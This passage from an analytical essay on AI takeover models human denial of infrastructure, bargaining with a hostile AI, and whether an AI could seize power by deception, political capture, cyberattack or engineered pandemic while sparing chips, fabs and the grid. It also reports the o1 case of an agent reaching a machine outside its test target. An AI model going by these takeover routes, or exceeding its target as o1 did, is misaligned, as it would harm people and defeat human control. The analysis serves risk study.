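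The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan. If an AI had done it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could not prepare for war with China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

Participants still had no plan after they learned the truth. They thought the government's ability to shut down compromised machines was poor, and they did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. Their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In the two runs that discussed the public's role, some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared losing equipment needed to resolve the crisis.

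Current and former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four runs, and advisers in a game don't face the consequences of their advice. The exercise is better evidence that a government would be confused than that it would be willing to use extreme weapons.

Humans also depend on much of what they would have to destroy. Data centers use so little of the world's electricity that blacking out a country to stop them would mostly hurt everyone else, which supports Vermeer's preference for local power cuts. Destroying only the AI sites would spare the grid but still be expensive. The sites on Epoch AI's map cost about $600 billion, at its estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt.

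Fear of nuclear war would mainly discourage attacks on infrastructure abroad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy document that left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that states have mostly carried out sabotage in wartime, and that destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the two powers. A war against an AI would weaken the taboo against peacetime sabotage, but attacking another country's data centers would still risk retaliation.

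A government that destroys data centers on its own soil runs little risk of retaliation. The United States and China hold about 82 percent of the world's AI computing power, so two governments could in principle remove most of it without attacking anyone. Copies of the AI could survive elsewhere, because the remaining 18 percent is more computing power than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Any country that kept its data centers would be sheltering the AI, perhaps without knowing it, and would gain an advantage over countries that destroyed theirs. Each government would therefore be tempted to wait for the others to go first.

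Destroying computing infrastructure to keep it from the AI would probably not stop the AI, but it would leave a victorious AI with far fewer chips. The threat of that loss would give humans leverage in negotiations.

### A threat that hurts the side that makes it

Measures that would cost the AI a lot mostly cost humans a lot as well.

| Measure | Main cost to humans | Loss to an AI that wins anyway |
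|---|---|---|
| Switching off data centers at home | Services that run on them | Small, since it can switch them on again |
| Destroying AI chips at home | The investment, and AI services for years | Large |
| Cutting the internet | Payments, communications, industrial controls | Small once it reconnects the networks |
| Electromagnetic pulse over large regions | Electricity and everything that depends on it | Large for the grid, uncertain for chips |
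| Striking data centers in another nuclear power | Risk of nuclear war | Large at the sites hit |

Destroying AI chips at home has the best ratio of harm to the AI to harm to humans. Whether humans would do even that depends on what they expect from defeat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans have a 5 percent chance of winning, and that denial would raise it to 15 percent but destroy 30 percent of everything they could hope to keep. Winning is worth 1 to them, and defeat is worth v, the share the AI would leave them. Their prospects are then

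without denial: 0.05 + 0.95v

with denial: 0.7 × (0.15 + 0.85v).

If the AI would leave defeated humans nothing, destroying infrastructure to keep it from the AI roughly doubles their prospects, from 0.05 to about 0.105. If the AI would leave them 30 percent, this denial lowers their prospects from about 0.34 to 0.28. Denial makes no difference to their prospects when the AI would leave them about 15 percent. The threat of denial is therefore most believable against an AI that people expect to be ruthless. An AI could weaken the threat by promising to treat defeated humans well, but only if people believed the promise.

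Once defeat is certain, destroying infrastructure to keep it from the AI no longer improves humans' odds and only destroys part of what they might have kept, so a rational government would have no reason to do it. Governments could still do it out of anger, because of earlier orders, or because they wrongly thought they could win. The owners and staff of a site might also act alone. *Against racing to AGI* makes the related point that sabotage between states deters only if leaders already believe in the threat. An AI that could read the RAND report would know that the players had no plan, which would give it reason to discount the threat, but it could not rule out a desperate act.

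The threat of denial could get humans a better deal even if the AI thinks denial is unlikely. If denial would make the AI lose 5 percent of the prize and has a 10 percent chance of happening, the AI's expected loss is 0.5 percent. If the AI has a 95 percent chance of victory and expects other losses of 2 percent, the most that humans could keep in a deal would rise from 7 to 7.5 percent.

The threat is less effective if the AI has a quieter way to win. In the earlier example, a quiet seizure was worth 0.90 to the AI and a limited war 0.93. If the threat of denial lowered the war's value by 0.04, to 0.89, the AI would switch to the quiet seizure, and humans could keep at most 10 percent instead of the 11 that the formula gives for the war. Beyond that point, a more frightening threat would not help humans unless they also made a quiet seizure harder.

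### Effect on the figures

The estimates for a quiet seizure stay as they were, because they already allow for a few people who act in time. The limited-war figures include strikes on the AI's sites and power lines, but not a broad campaign in which humans destroy equipment they still hold. Such a campaign would require humans to identify the sites that matter (a 50 percent chance), decide to sacrifice them (40 percent) and finish before the AI takes control (50 percent). That gives

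0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10.

These are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. The overall chance would be about 50 percent if each step had an 80 percent chance, and under 1 percent if each had a 20 percent chance.

An all-out war includes denial by definition, so the earlier figures already reflect it. The table shows what those figures would have been without denial, using whole-system estimates for power and fuel.

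| Component | Limited war, earlier figure | Limited war if denial happens | Limited war with a 10 percent chance of denial | All-out war without denial | All-out war with denial, earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and data centers | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Fabs | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Suppliers to the fabs | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Power stations | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
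| Grid equipment | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fuel supply | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

In a limited war, the estimate assumes that a denial campaign would destroy half of the AI computing power that survived the fighting and almost half of the fabs. Power stations and fuel would suffer less because humans need them. Recovery times would rise to those for all-out war, but because the assumed chance of such a campaign is 10 percent, the average rises only from six months to about eight for data centers and from three years to 3.2 for fabs.

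Without denial, the all-out estimate for data centers assumes that 55 percent of American and Chinese computing power would survive, along with 90 percent of the rest, or about 61 percent overall. For fabs, it assumes that 30 percent of Taiwan's capacity would survive instead of 10 percent, along with 40 percent of capacity elsewhere, or about 34 percent overall. On these figures, denial causes about a third of the data center losses in an all-out war and about a fifth of the losses in fabs and the grid. The AI could not prevent those losses just by aiming its own weapons well.

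## Whether a capable AI could win without wrecking what it needs

The damage estimates for a limited war assume that the AI fights roughly as a state would. But an AI that needs the chips and the power lines has a reason to protect them, and a very capable one might take power and break almost nothing. This argument from precision has four premises:

- **Motive.** The AI wants the compute base and the energy base intact.
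- **Choice of method.** It is able enough to pick methods that spare them.
- **Speed.** Humans lose before they can destroy them.
- **Upkeep.** The equipment keeps working after the humans who ran it have lost.

If all four premises are true, c, the cost of war to the AI, is close to zero, and the bargaining formula gives an AI that is sure to win no reason to concede anything. If the AI cannot avoid destroying the equipment, win fast enough or keep the machines running, c rises and humans have something to bargain with. If the motive premise is false, however, humans gain no leverage, because an AI that has no use for the equipment loses nothing when it burns.

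### Two accounts of how humans could lose

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that losing to an AI with very powerful reasoning ability would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. He also thinks such an AI would easily build up capabilities "independent of human infrastructure". His example is microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air.

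If Yudkowsky is right, the AI needs neither the old grid nor the fabs, and would lose little by wrecking them. His claim depends on a technology that nobody has built, and on an AI developing it without long rounds of physical experiment. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the most likely result of a rush to smarter-than-human AI as an AI that uses up the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process.

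Holden Karnofsky makes a case without superhuman intelligence in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, takes 10³⁰ operations to train and needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing power that trained it could then run it for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

The developer could run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the same chips.

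Under Karnofsky's assumption, an H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, could run ten copies of a human-level AI. The 16 million H100e in service at the end of 2025 could therefore have run about 160 million copies. If a war destroyed nine-tenths of them, the rest could still run 16 million. Nobody knows how much computing power a human-level AI would need, and it could be ten times more or less than Karnofsky assumes.

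Karnofsky accepts that the servers are vulnerable because humans could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of them. In his scenario, the AIs would therefore first acquire an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run servers and factories safely. They might get one through human allies, by deceiving the company running the AIs, or in a deal with a government. With enough weapons and allies, the headquarters would be as unattractive a target as many small countries are today.

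His essay focuses on whether the AIs would win and barely covers what would be left. The plan takes time and ends in open force, so it looks more like the limited war than the quiet seizure. A headquarters would help the AI in either case, because it is a reserve that humans would struggle to destroy.

### What each kind of method leaves standing

| Class of method | What it leaves standing | What it puts at risk |
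|---|---|---|
| Deception | Equipment, software and staff | All of it, if people find out in time to act |
| Political capture | Equipment and staff in the captured countries | Sites in countries that resist |
| Cyber | Nearly all equipment | Software and data, including on systems the AI never aimed at |
| Biological | All equipment | The people who run it |

Deception and political capture best fit the argument that an AI could win precisely enough to spare the infrastructure, because the people who run power plants and data centers would keep working. But these methods are slow, which gives people more chances to notice them. Biological weapons might defeat humans much faster, but they would also kill or disable those workers.

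An engineered pandemic would probably leave survivors. Vermeer, the RAND researcher who studied electromagnetic pulses, also led a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. His team considered extinction through engineered pandemics plausible but very hard to achieve, since some communities would isolate themselves. The team listed four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, people willing to help and hide it, and the ability to carry on without humans. An AI that only wanted to win would not need the first, and it would not need the last if it kept people working.

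### Damage through loss of operators

In a direct reply to Yudkowsky's picture, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, argues that an AI could make humans lose without winning itself. People run the power stations and make and install replacement parts. Graphics chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the knowledge involved exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. According to AI Impacts, an AI that killed all these people would destroy the system that keeps it running.

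Nobody knows how many people that system needs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, guessed that today's AI systems could not keep going without tens of millions of people, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee agreed. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain and count the people in it.

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine shows that equipment can survive a war and still be useless to the side that holds it. Russian troops captured it in March 2022 with its six reactors, 5.7 GW in all, largely undamaged. Nearly all of its capacity survived by the definition used for power stations, but it stopped supplying the grid that September and did not resume for at least three years. One obstacle was a lack of staff, whose number fell from about 11,000 to about 4,500 by early 2024, according to the International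 Atomic Energy Agency. Fighting also cut the station's power lines, and the collapse of a dam in 2023 drained the reservoir that supplied its cooling water.

### Could the AI manage without the operators?

People who think the AI would win anyway reply to AI Impacts that it could win without working fabs, as long as it was confident it could get them later. They also argue that data centers use so little of the world's electricity that fuel stocks would last far longer once everyone else stopped drawing power, and that an AI in control of the network could shut most of it down in an orderly way instead of letting it collapse. It could also accept slow, bulky chipmaking equipment that no company would buy today, because it would not have to compete on cost.

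Meanwhile, the AI could keep running on the chips it has. At the failure rates of 10 to 20 percent a year considered earlier, a third to three-fifths of them would still work after five years, but only 1 to 12 percent after twenty. Relying on existing chips is therefore a good plan if rebuilding takes five years but a poor one if it takes twenty.

Lee suspects rebuilding would take that long. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. The workers know which settings a particular machine needs, and much of that knowledge isn't written down. AI Impacts makes a similar point about robots, which could have hands as good as a person's and still lack the skills. An AI that removed the experts before testing whether it could do their work would be risking its own future.

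Cotra replies that firms will train AI on this unwritten knowledge because automating chip production is profitable, and that AI may become good enough at learning to work out the rest by trial and error. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep growing if every human died, is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance of that within twenty years below 10 percent, and his median estimate is fifty years.

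Lee and Cotra disagree less about AI that relies on some human workers. Lee accepts that an AI could run a whole society in which people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes that people wouldn't put up with it. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that AIs could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while they still depended on humans for important physical work.

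AI Impacts concedes that an AI might coerce or persuade the people it needs, but thinks that winning over all of them, spread across many countries, would be much harder than winning over a small chosen group. This objection is strong while the AI needs tens of millions of people, but it would be weak if automation reduced that to a few thousand, which is why Cotra wants to track the number.

The AI could also build its own machines before it moves against anyone. AI Impacts argues that people would notice, because it is much easier to see whether an AI is making chips or running its own power grid than to work out whether it is lying about its goals. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* agrees that ordinary robots and factories would be visible, and that humans would attack them before they were finished. In its scenario, an AI takes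 over one country and spends about a year building robots there, with chip factories as the main difficulty. The AI has to hide an industry that must grow to about the size of the world economy, and meanwhile other AIs can take other countries.

Visibility is a good safeguard against a secret robot factory, but an AI may have no need to hide its robots if people want them. In *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a coalition of AIs secretly controls the leading AI companies and persuades one of them to let it build helpful robots. The robots go on to automate the economy, and many people approve because the business is profitable. On this view, the hard part of killing humanity is automating the economy first, since the AIs would not want to inherit an economy that had stopped working. Cotra also expects AI companies, fabs and equipment makers to race to automate themselves.

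Even a very intelligent AI needs physical work done. Lee's examples are mining, logging, work on telephone poles and connecting cables in crawl spaces. Robots might do 99 percent of such a job, but if a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1 percent, that person has to be in Chile. Without maintenance, much of the grid might fail within days or weeks, long before the AI ran out of chips. New technology could shorten the supply chains, perhaps drastically, but developing it would take physical experiments, which are slower and more expensive than the simulated games in which AI has learned fastest.

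Some of the people whose work the AI needs would also resist, and the AI would get little ore from a mine it had to keep fighting for.

A commenter on the AI Impacts post complains that it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious ways around the difficulties. The commenter writes that everyone agrees an AI would need humans for more than zero days, and that the useful question is how many more. That seems right. The post makes a convincing case that killing everyone today would be suicidal for an AI, but a much weaker case that an AI would fail if it took control, kept the engineers at work and replaced them over ten years.

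### Stuxnet and NotPetya

The computer worm Stuxnet shows that software can be designed to damage one target and leave most of the other systems it infects working. Most analysts believe the United States and Israel built it, though neither has officially said so. Symantec, a security company, found that by September 2010, the year the worm was discovered, it had infected about 100,000 computers, about 60 percent of them in Iran. It was designed to interfere only with industrial equipment set up like that at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security in Washington estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010, roughly a tenth of those installed. Most other infected sites only had to remove the worm.

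Stuxnet is evidence that a capable attacker can choose what it breaks. Its precision took years of preparation. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the worm on the same type of centrifuge it targeted. An AI might need similar rehearsals to attack a power grid as precisely. Stuxnet's makers also had an easier task, because they wanted to damage machines, while a careful AI would want to take over thousands of machines and keep them running.

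In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from companies in Ukraine around the world within hours. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, but the malware also hit Russian firms, including the oil company Rosneft. The White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days, according to its chairman, and estimated its losses at $250 to 300 million.

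NotPetya caused an outage and left almost all the hardware intact. But the attackers either could not control where it spread or did not care, and Maersk recovered in ten days because its staff could work around the clock. An AI that disabled the world's computers this way and also lost the staff would have to repair them without human help.

### An invader that wanted the industry intact

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 partly for its grain, coal and oil. The Soviet government had time to react. By official count it moved about 1,500 large factories east in the second half of that year, and its engineers blew up the hydroelectric dam on the Dnieper before the Germans could take it.

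In August 1942 German troops reached the oil field at Maikop, north of the Caucasus, which had produced something like 40,000 barrels a day before the war. Germany had prepared a special brigade of oil technicians to restart it. But Soviet crews had wrecked the wells and removed or destroyed the equipment so thoroughly that the Germans were getting only about 70 barrels a day when they withdrew in January 1943, according to Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry, *The Prize*. Germany failed because the defenders had a year's warning and knew it wanted the oil.

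The German army had done much better in the west in 1940, when it defeated the Netherlands, Belgium and France in about six weeks and captured most of their industry undamaged, with the workers still there. French industrial output still fell by more than a third by 1941, largely because coal, oil and raw materials ran short. So a fast enough victory can save the factories, but they still need fuel and materials. An AI that controlled every supplier country would be better placed to provide these than Germany was.

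### An AI agent in a misconfigured test

A small case from 2024 bears on whether AI systems keep to their assigned targets. OpenAI was testing an early version of o1 on hacking puzzles, in which a model has to break into a target system and read a hidden text. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) reports that one target failed to start because of a bug. The model scanned the test network, found a control interface that the testers had left open on the host machine, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the hidden text.

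The model solved the puzzle by going through a machine that was not its target, though OpenAI judged the behavior benign. The model had nothing to protect, so the case is poor evidence of how an AI with a strong reason to be careful would behave. But it shows that a mistake by human testers can give an AI agent access to systems outside its task.

### Which premise fails at which level

| Premise | Many AIs of human ability, few robots | AI far above human ability, still tied to today's kind of industry | AI with technology that needs no human industry |
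|---|---|---|---|
| The AI wants the base intact | Strong | Strong | Weak, but damage then costs it little |
| It can choose methods that spare the base | Doubtful | Fairly strong | Strong |
| Humans lose before they can destroy it | Weak | Uncertain | Strong |
| The base keeps working afterward | Only if people stay at work | Depends on staff and robots | Hardly matters |

Human leverage should therefore be greatest against AIs of roughly human ability, which could perhaps win but would need both the equipment and the people. It nearly disappears against the kind of AI that Yudkowsky describes. The middle column is the hardest to judge and probably matters most for deals, because an AI at that level would be strong enough to expect to win but would still have something to lose.

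Mohseni's model puts the two sources of leverage into one expression. Let θ be the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without human workers and institutions, and γ the cost of conflict to the AI as a fraction of its full output. Provided that γ is no larger than θ, a deal that leaves humans better off than before AI exists if the share of resources they need, for their own welfare and to sustain their work, is below

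1 − θ + γ.

With invented values of 0.7 for θ and 0.02 for γ, the limit is 0.32, and 0.30 of that comes from the AI's dependence on people. If robots raise θ to 1, the limit falls to 0.02, and damage to equipment, previously a small part of the total, becomes the only leverage left. Mohseni assumes that θ rises with capability, but also mentions that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, so that the dependence never ends.

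Readers can check each premise against things that outsiders can observe, at least in part.

A capable AI's motive to protect infrastructure depends on how much hardware it needs, so that is the sign to watch. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that the best systems rely on expensive chips from a single dominant supplier and on very large data centers. If capable AI came to need far fewer chips, it would depend less on physical equipment, more like ordinary software, and would have less reason to protect the big sites. AI Impacts adds that the whole argument assumes long-term goals. An AI without them might not care about wrecking its own future, though it would also have less reason to seize power.

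The first evidence of whether an AI can choose methods that spare the equipment should come from tests of how often agents stay within their assigned targets. Success on physical systems the AI has never seen would be stronger evidence. Most published results so far concern software.

The evidence about speed concerns human readiness, such as whether governments have rehearsed shutting down their own AI sites and whether companies catch small attempts at deception before they grow. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, since civil wars also tend to start quickly once rebels see a chance to act together. The American players in RAND's exercise had no plan even after they knew what they were facing.

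Upkeep is the easiest premise to measure. Lee would track how many humanoid robots firms make, what they cost, how often they break and how hard they are to repair. Cotra would also track the quality of robot hands and survey which steps in chipmaking and power generation still need people. If specialised machines take over most tasks and firms keep hiring people for the last few percent, as Lee expects, the industrial base will still need human operators for a long time.

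### Figures for a careful AI

A careful AI can avoid damage that its own weapons would cause, and some of what happens near military targets. It has much less influence over what humans aim at. The corrected limited-war figures assume that it avoids half of the earlier losses from fighting for fabs, suppliers, power stations and fuel, a third for grid equipment, and a quarter for data centers, which humans would attack on purpose. They also assume that it wins sooner, so that a denial campaign has only a 25 percent chance of finishing in time instead of 50 percent. The overall chance of such a campaign falls from 10 percent to

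0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05.

For data centers, the loss from fighting drops from 20 to 15 percent, and a denial campaign would halve what is left. The expected surviving fraction is

0.85 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.83.

The estimate for an all-out war assumes that a careful AI avoids a quarter of the losses that fighting alone would cause. Deliberate destruction to keep infrastructure from the other side then eliminates the same proportion of what remains as before.

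| Component | Limited war, earlier figure with a 10 percent chance of denial | Limited war, careful AI | All-out war, earlier figure | All-out war, careful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and data centers | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Fabs | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Suppliers to the fabs | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Power stations | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Grid equipment | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
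| Fuel supply | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Fabs gain the most in a limited war, because most of the damage assumed for them was incidental and came from their location. The quiet-seizure figures remain at 0.97 to 0.99. Recovery times are also unchanged, although they may now be too long for fabs in a limited war, because fewer machines would need replacing.

The shares of loss that the AI could avoid are guesses. With perfect precision and no human strikes, every limited-war figure would be close to 1. Precision may matter more for which of the test cases the AI chooses. An AI good enough to achieve the careful figures in a war might also be able to seize power quietly, and would then have no need to fight.

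None of these figures counts the loss of operators, because each row measures equipment and assumes that everything else works. People who can run the equipment therefore need an estimate of their own:

| Test case | Share of operators still at work | Plausible range | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet seizure | 0.95 | 0.50 to 1 | A few months |
| Limited war | 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.95 | Two years |
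| All-out war | 0.35 | 0.05 to 0.70 | Five years or more |

The limited-war figure is about halfway between Zaporizhzhia, where roughly two-fifths of the staff remained, and western Europe in 1940, where most people went back to work. The all-out figure assumes that half of the trained people survive and that 70 percent of those keep working. Recovery depends on training. TSMC sent recruits for its Arizona fab to Taiwan to learn from experienced engineers for a year to eighteen months, but after an all-out war there might be few engineers left to teach. Capable robots would shorten every recovery time in the table.

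The share of operators who survive limits output, as the electricity supply does, but less strictly. A power station can often run for a while with half its staff, though a fab probably cannot. If an AI killed nearly everyone, output would be close to zero even if it broke no machines.

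## Turning damage into delay, and delay into a price

To estimate how much the AI would lose from a war, we have to convert the surviving fractions of chips, fabs and power lines into years of delay, and then those years into a share of the prize.

### Lost chips and lost factories

How much worse it is to lose factories than chips depends on how fast the world's AI computing power is growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the stock tripled in 2025 and projects similar growth in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a slightly lower figure of 2.6-fold in a year as of November 2026. Epoch AI also reports that the capacity manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The 3.3-fold average since 2022 includes the 2023 surge, so 2.6 is the better guide to the growth a war would interrupt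 now.

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power when a war ends and would have had 260 a year later, because factories would have added 160. If the war destroyed 90 of the original units but spared the factories, the AI has 10 + 160 = 170 after a year. As a share of the path without a war, that is

(2.6 − 0.9) ÷ 2.6 = 0.65.

If the factories are gone too, only the 10 old units remain, or 0.1 ÷ 2.6 = 4 percent of the path.

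| What the war does | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 260 | 676 | 1,758 |
| Destroys 90 percent of the chips | 170 (65 percent) | 586 (87 percent) | 1,668 (95 percent) |
| Stops the factories for a year, spares every chip | 100 (38 percent) | 260 (38 percent) | 676 (38 percent) |
| Does both | 10 (4 percent) | 170 (25 percent) | 586 (33 percent) |

Losing nine-tenths of the chips delays the AI less than losing a year of production. Destroying chips removes a fixed amount from a total that keeps growing, so the delay shrinks. In the second row of the table, the AI is five months behind after one year, less than two months behind after two years and about three weeks behind after three. If the factories stop for a year, the AI stays a year behind its original path permanently.

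The pace of production makes this easy to believe. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is a tenth of what all manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

Factories need investment to expand, however. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70 percent a year, while AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Total investment in AI chips and data centers will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's output, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing quickly. If the stock of chips only doubled each year, an AI that lost 90 percent of its chips would, a year later, have 55 percent of the stock it would have had without the loss, instead of 65 percent. If the stock grew by half each year,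 the AI would have 40 percent.

Counting operations per second may also overstate the loss, since newer chips have improved more at the work AI agents do than in raw speed. Capacity for that work grew 4.6-fold in the year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, an AI that lost 90 percent of its chips would recover within a year to 80 percent of the capacity it would otherwise have had.

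### A model of strikes between rival states

A quantitative model of strikes on AI infrastructure reaches a similar result through more steps. In the model, the United States or China attacks the other's computing power to stop it from building a superintelligence. The model assumes that the country under attack keeps racing and pays whatever it takes to stay on schedule.

The model starts with a target, the amount of "effective compute" needed to train an AI of a given ability. Effective compute is the number of operations a developer can run, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms, so a method that halves the operations needed for the same result doubles effective compute. A forecast of the world's chip supply then gives each country's computing power. China starts with about 14 percent of the world total, which the model lowers to 9 percent by the time of the strikes to account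 for expected tighter limits on imports, smuggling and remote access. Software also improves, faster when researchers have more computing power for experiments. The model then removes some of the country's computing power and compares when the country would reach the target with and without that loss.

| Scenario | What the strikes hit | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, chips | Half to nine-tenths of installed computing power | Very little |
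| Minimal, production | Chip production only | A peak delay almost ten times as long, if the strikes come early |
| Medium | Installed computing power and production together | About the same peak, but the strikes stay effective until later |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90 percent of all new computing power as it appears | The longest delays |

The delays range from roughly one to five years. Strikes in the last year before a superintelligence would have arrived delay it by no more than three years in any scenario. By then most of the chips needed for the final stage are already running, so stopping production achieves little, and software has become efficient enough to make up for much of the lost hardware.

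The country under attack can also pool its surviving computing power. In the model, its government gives nine-tenths of this to the leading developer, which stops serving customers and does only research. Pooling nearly cancels the effect of the medium strikes. After a strike on production alone, the leading developer can end up with more computing power than it would have had in peace, because the attack prompted the government to take chips from everyone else.

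*Against racing to AGI* also predicts that sabotage would only buy time, and adds that some advances don't depend on large clusters in particular places. Both analyses are limited as evidence about war with an AI because they concern attacks between states that otherwise keep functioning.

### What changes when the AI has already won

Some differences make the delay longer for an AI that has just fought humanity. The model removes only computing power and leaves the country's power stations, engineers and government budget in place. An AI that had won an all-out war might have about a third of its trained operators and a third of the grid left.

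The model's finding that late strikes on production achieve little doesn't apply to an AI that wants to keep growing. A country racing to complete one training run can do without the factories once it has enough chips for that run. The AI would keep needing more chips, so losing production hurts it whenever the war comes.

Other differences shorten the delay. The model's longest delays require an attacker who keeps destroying new computing power, and an AI that had won would face no such attacker. Algorithms survive as long as one copy does. Pooling should also help a victor more than a country, because a victor can take every machine in the world. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. If an AI ran on a tenth of the world's computing power before an all-out war and then captured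 the 47 percent that survived, it would have more than four times as much as before.

That gain offsets less of what the AI would lose by going to war than it seems to. The alternative is a deal, and a generous deal would also give the AI more computing power than it has today, without the damage. Pooling mainly lowers the chance that the AI wins but cannot rebuild.

### How many years each war would take from the AI

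The table lists the fraction of each component that would survive if the AI fights carefully, and how long each would take to recover. The power, grid and fuel figures cover the whole system, not only the part serving data centers.

| Component | Quiet seizure | Limited war | All-out war |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and data centers | 0.99, under a month | 0.83, six months | 0.47, two years |
| Fabs | 0.97, two months | 0.81, three years | 0.29, five years |
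| Suppliers to the fabs | 0.98, one month | 0.89, two years | 0.41, five years |
| Power stations | 0.99, one month | 0.89, two years | 0.56, seven years |
| Grid equipment | 0.99, one month | 0.79, three years | 0.34, eight years |
| Fuel supply | 0.98, one month | 0.89, one year | 0.52, four years |
| Operators | 0.95, a few months | 0.70, two years | 0.35, five years or more |

To get one delay from this, it helps to work out the shortest and the longest that would fit the figures. The shortest assumes that whatever survives keeps expanding at the prewar pace of 2.5-fold a year. If a fraction f of production survives, the time needed to grow back is

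ln(1/f) ÷ ln(2.5).

The scarcest component limits production, so f is the smallest figure among the fabs, their suppliers and the operators. In an all-out war the fabs are scarcest, at 0.29, and the formula gives a delay of 1.35 years. In a limited war the operators are scarcest, at 0.70, and the delay is about five months. A quiet seizure causes a delay of about three weeks.

The longest delay comes from assuming that nothing expands until the repairs are complete. After a quiet seizure, that delay is a few months. After a limited war, the fabs take three years to repair and their suppliers two, so production is five years late if the repairs have to happen one after the other. After an all-out war, the delay is ten years, or much more if nobody can retrain the operators.

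The short estimates are too optimistic because the 2.5-fold growth includes better chip designs and rising investment, while fabs and machine makers expand much more slowly. The long estimates are too pessimistic because most of the fabs would keep running through a limited war, and an AI would not wait for the last repair before it built anything new. Reasonable middle values are 0.2 years for a quiet seizure, two years for a limited war and eight years for an all-out war. The all-out figure is near the long end of its range because so little would be left to expand from.

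### What a year is worth to the AI

An AI that wanted as many resources as possible over the very long run would lose almost nothing from a delay of eight years. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how much an AI would lose by keeping humans alive while it expanded its industry across the Earth and beyond. Keeping them alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would lose the AI "probably well less than one billionth" of the resources it could eventually reach.

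A short delay would lose an AI little because there is so much beyond the Earth. Stars burn for billions of years, so nearly all of them would still be there for a civilisation that set out a year later. The expansion of the universe carries some distant galaxies out of reach each year, but only a tiny fraction of the total. Other estimates of what an AI would gain by killing humans to save time range from a billionth to a trillionth of its resources.

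Redwood Research describes the work as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and its estimate covers the delay from sparing people, not from rebuilding fabs. But a year of repairs delays the expansion as much as a year lost to any other cause. If each year of delay loses less than a billionth of the total, the eight years after an all-out war would lose less than eight billionths. Even a century of rebuilding would lose less than a ten-millionth, so no plausible mistake in the repair times would matter.

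This assumes that the AI is patient, meaning that its goals lose little value if they are delayed by a year. Redwood Research makes an exception for AIs that are effectively "impatient", whose goals lose more than a millionth of their value with each month of delay. It also considers these AIs less dangerous, because a takeover is worth less to them if they lose much of the benefit while fighting, and because they are more likely to accept a deal.

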